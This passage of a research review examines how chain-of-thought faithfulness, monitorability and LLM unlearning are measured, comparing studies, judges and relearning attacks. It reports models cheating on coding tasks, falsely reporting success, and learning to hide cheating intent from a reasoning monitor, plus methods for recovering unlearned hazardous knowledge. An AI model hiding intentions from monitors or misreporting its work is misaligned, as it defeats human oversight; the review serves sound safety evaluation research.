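The two classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, so the observed agreement is pₒ = 0.565. The pipeline labels 97.2% of the cases as acknowledged and the Sonnet judge labels 53.9%, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

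Kappa is this low because the two classifiers apply different thresholds, not because one of them labels at random. The table shows that the Sonnet judge accepted only two cases that the pipeline rejected, while the pipeline accepted 883 that the judge rejected, so the two rank the cases in nearly the same order. Given how often each classifier used each label, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064. With metadata hints, the disagreements ran in both directions, 151 one way and 297 the other, so the classifiers were partly detecting different things.

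Young gives an example on which the pipeline and the Sonnet judge disagree. A model notes that a professor suggested B, describes its own careful analysis, and says that it also arrived at B. The pipeline counts this as an acknowledgement, but the Sonnet judge does not, because the model presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Both labels are defensible. The model probably did not reach B independently, since the case is in the sample only because the model switched to B after seeing the hint. But anyone who reads the reasoning will learn that there was a hint.

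The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so how much the ranking changes is uncertain.

Young did not collect human labels, so the study cannot show which classifier agrees most with a careful reader. The text search's rates for the five types of hint also need caution, because they average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, but its overall rate is 74.4%. Its rates for the 12 models do match the overall rate. The figures for the pipeline and the Sonnet judge are consistent with their overall rates by both hint type and model.

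### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% and 74.8%

DeepSeek-R1 is the only model that both Chen and colleagues and Young tested. It scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' earlier study, but 74.8% with Young's Sonnet judge and 94.8% with Young's pipeline. Young's 1,193 cases for this model give a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

The classifier is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between the 39% and the 74.8%, since changing it moved the rate by 20 points within Young's data. But Chen and colleagues also used a version of Claude Sonnet as their judge, so both figures come from the same family of judge models. Two teams using similar judges can still apply different standards if their instructions differ.

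The mix of hints may also have contributed. Unethical and grader hints, which models acknowledge fairly often, make up 59% of Young's cases. Giving the five hint types in the table equal weight would lower the Sonnet judge's average across all 12 models from 69.7% to 63.3%. The two teams also used different prompts and different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

Young concludes that the figures measure different constructs and so do not contradict each other. That may be right, but both the outputs and the judge changed between the studies, so it is unclear from the data how much each contributed. Having both judges label both sets of outputs would settle this. If the earlier judge also scored Young's outputs at about 39%, the gap would come from the definition. If it scored them at about 75%, the gap would come from the model's behaviour or how the researchers questioned the model.

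### Interventions on the reasoning

Whereas hint tests change the question, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If the answer stayed the same without the original reasoning, it did not depend on what that reasoning said. They found that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

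In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a finer version to 16 models. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed (necessity). They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it was enough to produce the answer (sufficiency). Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.86 on school mathematics. GPT-5.4 scored almost zero when it judged whether film reviews were positive, because removing a sentence changed its answer only 0.1% of the time.

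The same model could score very differently on different tasks. For two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, removing a sentence changed 91% to 93% of answers in mathematics but only 36% to 40% in film reviews. A single faithfulness rate for either model would hide this difference.

But low necessity has more than one explanation. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, so the reasoning helped. Yet removing any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. If a model writes 12 × 4 = 48 and then uses 48 in the next line, deleting the multiplication will have little effect on the answer, even though the model needed it when it wrote the solution.

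Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The two DeepSeek models are weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek made them by training other developers' models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary raised necessity only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Tutek and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's parameters. Suppose a model says that a metal spoon left in hot soup will burn your hand, and one step of its reasoning is that metal conducts heat. The researchers train the model to forget that step while limiting changes to its other outputs. They then ask the question again without allowing written reasoning. If the answer changes, the step probably expressed knowledge that the answer relied on.

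The test counts the whole chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer, so longer reasoning has more chances to pass. It works only for questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. A changed answer could also mean that unlearning damaged related knowledge.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any readable account must leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other considerations that shaped the answer.

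They first repeated the usual hint test on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to these apparently unfaithful cases. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could check by unlearning had a step the answer relied on.

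Next, they asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that followed the hint. If c of those mention it, the probability that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. The probability barely rose when the hint was in the question's metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option.

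Their causal evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The direct route runs from the prompt to the answer, and the indirect route runs through the reasoning. To measure the indirect route, the researchers gave the model the original question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the hinted answer:

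indirect effect = average of [p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)]

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three question sets. The hint influenced the answers partly through reasoning that didn't mention it, so the models were not simply justifying answers they had already chosen.

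The evidence from repeated attempts is the weakest part of the argument. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89). A high figure across 16 attempts is therefore compatible with a low rate per attempt, and a monitor normally reads only one attempt. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But if a model mentions a metadata hint in only 0.1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is just 1.6%, which would look flat on their chart.

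They also attribute much of the omission to limited space. But in Chen and colleagues' two larger models, unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, which is the opposite of what this explanation would predict.

Measurement error affects this study too. The judge model agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found 31% of the chains that did. Raw agreement was high mainly because mentions were rare. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.2. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

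The mediation result is harder to dismiss, but it does not make the reasoning safe to rely on. In the earlier used-car example, the brother-in-law's remark might lead the model to write a one-sided passage about the red car's low mileage, and that passage might then produce the recommendation. The reasoning would be a real cause of the answer, but the buyer would still not learn that the remark had influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not prove that the reasoning is a sham. A hint test is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether a reader will find out about a hidden influence.

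### Two related families of measure

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving a model on one measure of faithfulness also improves it on others. They divided the measures into two types. *Contextual* measures change the prompt or the written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did. *Parametric* measures change the model itself, as Tutek and colleagues did.

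For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one measure. They trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain, then tested it on the other measures. They ran the experiment on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of questions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual measures | Parametric measure | 40 of 48 |
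| Parametric measure | Contextual measures | 47 of 55 |
| One contextual measure | Other contextual measures | 96 of 144 |

Sun and colleagues call the two families "positively coupled, yet asymmetric". The coupling is clear from the table, but the asymmetry is not, because the success rates in the first two rows are nearly equal, at 83% and 85%. They base the claim of asymmetry mainly on how much the gains varied in size. On one set of questions, training on the filler test achieved about 79% of the parametric gain from direct training, while training on the test that cuts reasoning short achieved only about 23%. Parametric training improved both of these contextual measures in all 11 combinations of model, training method and question set that the researchers counted.

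The counts in the table are a form of vote counting by direction, and the combinations are far from independent because they reuse the same three models. Still, in the last row, contextual measures improved one another only two-thirds of the time, so a model that becomes more faithful by one test may not become more faithful by a similar one. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because of the classifier problem Young had found, so their results do not show how acknowledging a hint relates to either family of measures.

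### Monitorability tests

A developer may care more about whether the reasoning reveals misconduct than about whether it is faithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most practical purposes don't require establishing faithfulness. They built three types of monitorability test, each with a different way of determining the right answer.

*Intervention* tests extend the hint test. The researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms, and see whether the monitor can detect its influence. *Process* tests use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. One example is calculating the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts identified three methods, all using relativity, so a model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them,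 and the monitor must find evidence of that method in the reasoning. *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that the researchers can verify independently. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to detect it.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

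Intervention tests need an adjustment because some models would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of these answers. This standard is lenient, because if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed as it would without a hint, the hint would have caused 94% of them. Ordinary hint tests err in the other direction by attributing every switched answer to the hint. When Guan and colleagues released most of the tests in 2026, they added a filter to make the estimates more reliable where random variation is large relative to the effect.

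Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. Monitoring failed most clearly on tasks where tools did not work and the model falsely reported success. Such a lie takes little planning, so the model may not need to write anything about it. OpenAI designed the tests, developed several of the models and supplied the main monitor, so replication by other groups would be valuable.

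Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they tested. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is less reassuring. It examined two indirect indicators of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models with better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls these indicators imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

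Both findings can be true, because Guan and colleagues measured how often monitors succeeded with 2025 models, while the later study measured abilities that could make monitors fail in future. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Tests at the UK AI Security Institute suggest that models are already becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

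Training may also be able to improve monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to strengthen the statistical link between their reasoning and their output. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. The gains correlated with improved faithfulness, although neither property guarantees the other.

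### Penalising the reasoning during training

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied cheating that a model picked up while OpenAI trained it to write code, rather than using artificial tests such as planted hints or impossible tasks. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave that intention out of its reasoning but went on cheating.

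Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved. Baker and colleagues applied the penalty as an experiment, so the result cannot show how often ordinary training has this effect. It is still good evidence that training can make a model's reasoning less informative about its conduct, and that evidence does not depend on whether a model treats an artificial hint as worth mentioning.

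### Disagreements about models and about definitions

Some of these disagreements reflect differences in how models behave, because they remain when researchers keep the measure fixed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledges hints far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash, by 50 points as measured by Young's Sonnet judge and 60 as measured by the pipeline. The contrast between mathematics and film reviews in the two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models was also found with a single measure. Data on more models and tasks would help explain such differences.

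Other disagreements are about definitions, because they appear when researchers apply different measures to the same outputs. The 43-point gap on sycophancy hints is the clearest example. Testing another 10,000 cases would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't close it, since someone would still have to decide whether a passing mention of the hint counts. Much of Zaman and Srivastava's dispute with hint tests is also about definitions. A chain of thought can leave out the hint and still help cause the answer, and the two sides disagree about which of those facts "faithful" should describe.

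The two scores for DeepSeek-R1 cannot yet go in either group. Until someone separates the effect of the judge from that of the outputs, a reviewer can reasonably compare Young's 12 rates from the Sonnet judge with one another. Adding the 25% and 39% from Chen and colleagues before then would risk mistaking a change of definition for a difference between models.

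## Experiments on whether unlearning lasts

Studies of unlearning, like those of faithfulness, differ in how they test for success. After unlearning, researchers typically test the model on the forget set and the retain set, hoping for a low score on the first and an unchanged score on the second. More careful studies add a stress test, in which researchers try to recover the knowledge.

The phone company in the earlier example could say that its model had forgotten a customer's address after any of these results:

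| Result | How researchers test it | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer answers | Ask the original questions | A reworded question brings out the address |
| Other questions do not bring out the answer | Reword or translate the questions, or hold a longer conversation | The address is still in the parameters, and a little training restores it |
| Further training does not restore the answer quickly | Train the model on related material and ask again (a relearning test) | Longer or different training restores it |

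### Losing the words but keeping the fact

A model can pass the weakest of these tests without forgetting anything. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. A model can know about these authors only from the benchmark's training data. When asked which language one author usually writes in, the model replied after unlearning, "She mainly writes in English", which was the fact it was supposed to lose. The probability of its original, longer answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap with that answer from 1.00 to 0.20, so both automatic scores indicated success.

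They attribute this to the fact that a language model's probabilities for all possible responses add up to one. Training that makes one sentence less likely must therefore make others more likely, and these are often paraphrases. A cruder unlearning method made the model repeat the word "always" instead of answering. Its scores suggested perfect forgetting, although the model was unusable.

Other teams found similar gaps between the original questions and new ones. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. The model did well on the developers' measure, but its advantage over the original model shrank when the team asked trivia questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, recovered supposedly forgotten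 information by making small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that many unlearning methods also failed when a dialogue or a request for correction came before the question. Stronger unlearning helped but made responses worse. The experiments covered only two mid-sized models and multiple-choice questions.

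### Relearning tests

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out to distinguish removing a fact from hiding it. Their definition of removal uses an imaginary change of history. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost the date would end up with parameters that were not predictably different. In symbols:

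I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the original set of parameters, U(θ) is the set after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model still holds the facts it was trained to forget, so Deeb and Roger used a relearning test. They divided the forget set at random, trained the unlearned model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157, because training it on the tested facts would teach it those facts again. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If the training restored the tested facts, the model must have kept them in some form.

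They tried three unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One was RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted topic. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Their main measure was:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

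For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because guessing on four-option questions already gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original's margin over guessing, which would still be a clear failure to remove the facts.

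The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added through later training. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to what guessing would produce, but it remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added late is more superficial and easier to erase. They tested only one set of such facts, but TOFU also adds its facts late, so good results on it may overstate how well a method would remove what a model learned in pretraining.

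The researchers also tested whether retraining could detect knowledge that was definitely still there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%. However, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others, so a poor recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

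### Methods that report better resistance

Later methods have done better on relearning tests, but some of the tests were easier. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) filter selected information out of the model's internal activity. After five rounds of relearning, accuracy on the forgotten material was 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for other methods. They assumed that an attacker could get only related material, so they unlearned one biology topic and retrained the model on two others. The result does not show what would happen if the attacker had some of the forgotten facts.

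In their preliminary experiments, one deletion could also partly undo another. Unlearning biology by running training in reverse reduced accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. That accuracy rose to 41.1% after the model unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after it unlearned physics. A company that receives a new deletion request every week would need to retest its earlier deletions.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's more demanding test and offer an explanation for why unlearning is fragile. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. Across many texts, these lists vary greatly along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and relearning restores those first. Their approximation for the share of a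 change that relearning reverses is:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps to recover as much. Xiao and colleagues therefore excluded the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, which concentrated the changes in the other directions.

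The table shows their results on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark that tests knowledge related to cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions. CIR is a 2025 technique by Sondej and Yang, and MCU is the new method. The last column gives the accuracy above 25% as a share of the original model's margin over 25%.

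| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

The new method barely reduced general knowledge, lowering accuracy on the MMLU exam from 65.1% to 64.7%. This is substantial progress on the kind of test that RMU failed. But the result can depend on the settings. On biology questions, accuracy after relearning was 26.4% when the researchers excluded eight directions and 36.7% when they excluded two. They did not test whether hostile prompts or quantization (storing the parameters at lower precision to save memory) could recover the unlearned knowledge.

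Relearning can also happen by accident, when harmless training brings back forgotten material. The conclusion from an earlier benchmark was that training on a closely related topic was the most dangerous. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmark's most relevant dataset was also larger, so the model received more training on it. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, most of the difference disappeared. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much as passages about the character.

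Experiments on TOFU suggest that similar sentence structure matters more than shared subject matter in restoring unlearned information. Training on questions about other authors' names restored the forgotten authors' full names more reliably than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. In one setting, the related facts restored nothing, while the similarly worded questions worked after a few updates. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made this kind of recovery less likely.

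Relearning tests take a lot of compute, so a predictor that takes less would be useful. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose scoring an unlearning method by whether it changes the parameters most important to the forget set and spares those important to the retain set. They found this more reliable than measuring how far the parameters had moved overall. The score could help developers choose which methods to test, but if a test recovers the removed knowledge, the unlearning did not last, even if the method scored well.

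### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave the unwanted material out of the training data. The model never had the knowledge, so this is not unlearning, but it addresses the same problem and provides a baseline for comparison.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They filtered out text related to biological threats, using a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. In one version, a small classifier then chose which flagged documents to remove. The stricter version removed all of them, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

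The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after training, which usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, but did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

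Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether developers could improve on filtering by suppressing a topic throughout pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless test case and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

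To measure resistance, they trained each finished model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million training tokens this took. Token filtering removes individual medical words and phrases. For RMU, they applied it after ordinary filtering.

| Model parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
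|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

The advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model. But every model reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. They trained each model from scratch only once, so it is uncertain how much the results would vary between training runs.

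The two studies' results on filtering differ greatly but don't necessarily contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 300 million tokens of training, while filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model failed after 0.10 million. However, O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text. A model can get much better at predicting papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning many medical facts. The studies also used models of different sizes and covered different topics. The factor of 20 is therefore meaningful within Glarou and Jaggi's study but can't be used to scale O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens.

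### Testing the measures themselves

Most of these results depend on a score meant to show whether a model has the knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such measures. They trained 30 models on the TOFU facts and 30 on similar material without them, varying the format and wording, so they knew which models had the knowledge. A good measure should score those models higher.

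They summarised this separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, had an AUC of 0.79, so it put about 190 of the 900 possible pairs (30 × 30) in the wrong order.

They then used roughly 400 unlearned models to check whether each measure's verdict survived quantization and relearning. For relearning, they compared an unlearned model with one that had never seen the forget set:

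relearning score = rise in the score of the model that never saw the facts / rise in the score of the unlearned model

The maximum score is 1. If the unlearned model gains 40 points from training that gives the other model only 20, the score is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model had retained some of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

| Measure | What it examines | Separation (AUC) | Quantization | Relearning |
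|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | Preference for correct over incorrect answers | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | How much of a text the model can complete | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of reworded answers | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength had the best overall score, but no measure was best at everything. Truth ratio separated the two groups best but did poorly under relearning, while the probability of paraphrased answers did the opposite. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models so that others could test new measures in the same way. Their own test used one model with 1 billion parameters and facts added after pretraining, so the ranking may differ for larger models or for knowledge learned during pretraining.

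The best measure may also differ for other kinds of model. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to 13 measures for models that process images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, did best overall.

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods and found that different ways of combining the scores produced very different rankings. One method had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a model that had never seen the facts scored only 0.31. The method had gone too far and made the model behave unlike one that had never seen them, which could reveal that someone had tried to delete something.

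### Why one recovery can outweigh ten successes

Robustness is a worst-case claim, and Deeb and Roger build this into their goal, which is to find the unlearning method that leaves the lowest accuracy after the most successful attack. For a particular method and a budget B, the quantity of interest is:

worst-case accuracy = the highest accuracy after any attack that costs no more than B

Nobody can try every attack, so an experiment can only set a lower bound on the highest accuracy that an attack could reach. Suppose ten teams attack a model and each leaves it at 26% on four-option questions, barely above guessing. Their results show only that the maximum is at least 26%. If an eleventh team raises the model to 60%, the maximum is at least 60%, however many other attacks fail.

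The ten-to-one count and the mean accuracy of 29% would both suggest that the unlearning is robust, because they describe how a typical attack performs. That would be useful if attackers chose their methods at random, but they can read the eleventh team's paper and copy what worked. If the ten failed attacks were strong and varied, they still make it less likely that other easy attacks exist. They are much weaker evidence of this if they were all versions of the same attack.

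Without the budget B, every possible method would fail by this argument, including DETER, since every model in that study eventually reached the target. The budget should reflect the resources a real attacker could have. O'Brien and colleagues' longest training attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Resisting them is impressive compared with earlier methods, but does not show that a model would withstand a well-funded attacker.

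An experiment that recovers unlearned knowledge refutes only the claim it tested. RMU's failure does not show that MCU will fail, since the two methods change different parts of the model's internal activity. But it does make a developer's assurance less convincing if the only evidence is tests that RMU also passed. Deeb and Roger found that RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training, failed when they searched more thoroughly for effective training settings. A new method therefore needs testing by people with a reason to try hard to break it.

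The more serious objection, which Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, is that some tests may teach the model new information and then count it as recovered knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about authors it had never encountered. The model could not have remembered those facts, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions.

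Prompts can cause the same problem. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that adds an optimised string of 100 tokens to each question. They estimate that encoding enough answers to reach the reported accuracy would take about 1,430 bits, and the string can hold about 1,500. The string could therefore have contained those answers, which makes the result hard to interpret. In their own experiment, a string optimised on a second model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

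With the attack, an unlearned model also scored differently depending on the answer format: 53.9% when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The model may have become better at multiple-choice tests without regaining much usable knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Retraining could teach a model to do this and appear to restore dangerous knowledge.

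These objections weaken Deeb and Roger's result but do not overturn it. Deeb and Roger checked that a model with no knowledge of the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training, so little could be guessed from the questions themselves. They could not easily run this check for facts from pretraining, where the 88% figure applies, because they had no otherwise identical model that had never seen those facts. But recovery was also high for the years of historical events, and choosing the longest answer does not help when every answer is a year.

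Evidence that a model has recovered unlearned knowledge should include a comparison with a model that never had it, and the recovery should also appear when the model has to answer in its own words. A reviewer should not let one dramatic result outweigh ten careful ones if it lacks these checks.

### Comparing the lowest cost of recovery

A more useful summary compares the least training anyone has needed so far to recover the knowledge with the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it. In this invented example, ten teams attack each of two unlearned models. The original model scored 62% on four-option questions, and the teams count 60% as a recovery. Failed attacks leave the score at 26%. A model that never saw the material needs 50 million training tokens to reach 60%.

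| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that recovered the knowledge | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Verdict by majority | Robust | Not robust |
| Mean accuracy after attack | 29.4% | 46.4% |
| Lowest cost of recovery found so far | 0.2 million tokens | 40 million tokens |
| Cost relative to a model that never saw the material | 0.4% | 80% |

The count and the mean both favour Method X, but someone has found a way to undo it with 0.4% of the training needed to teach the facts from scratch, so the model probably kept most of what it was supposed to lose. Even the easiest of the six recoveries from Method Y took nearly as much training as teaching the facts to a model that had never known them. A company worried about a determined attacker should prefer Method Y.

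The lowest cost of recovering unlearned knowledge can only fall as more people try, so a method that nobody has tested seriously will look better than one that has survived years of attacks. Reviewers should therefore report how many kinds of attack researchers tried and how much they spent. The figure also depends on a single experiment, the cheapest recovery, so that result is the most important one to replicate.

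The smallest retraining set reported to reverse most of RMU's effect had only five examples. Feng and colleagues cite a test by Łucki and colleagues in which training on these examples, taken from the retain set, raised accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples of other material are unlikely to have taught the model so many biology facts, although they may have restored its ability to handle the question format. Xiao and colleagues' later retraining results also count against RMU.

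The evidence for newer methods is harder to express as the amount of training needed to undo them. Xiao and colleagues report how much accuracy returned after a fixed amount of retraining, not how much a full recovery would take. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models hold up better when further training is the only attack, but a user can still supply the missing facts in the prompt. The knowledge may be absent from the parameters, but the model can still help someone who has found the right document.

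## Meta-analysis, with a worked example on twelve models

Young's 12 acknowledgement rates from the Sonnet judge suit a meta-analysis better than most results in AI safety, because every model received the same questions and hints and the same judge labelled all the answers. Treating each model as a study therefore gives a fair test of what a meta-analysis adds to a vote count. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describes most of the methods used here.

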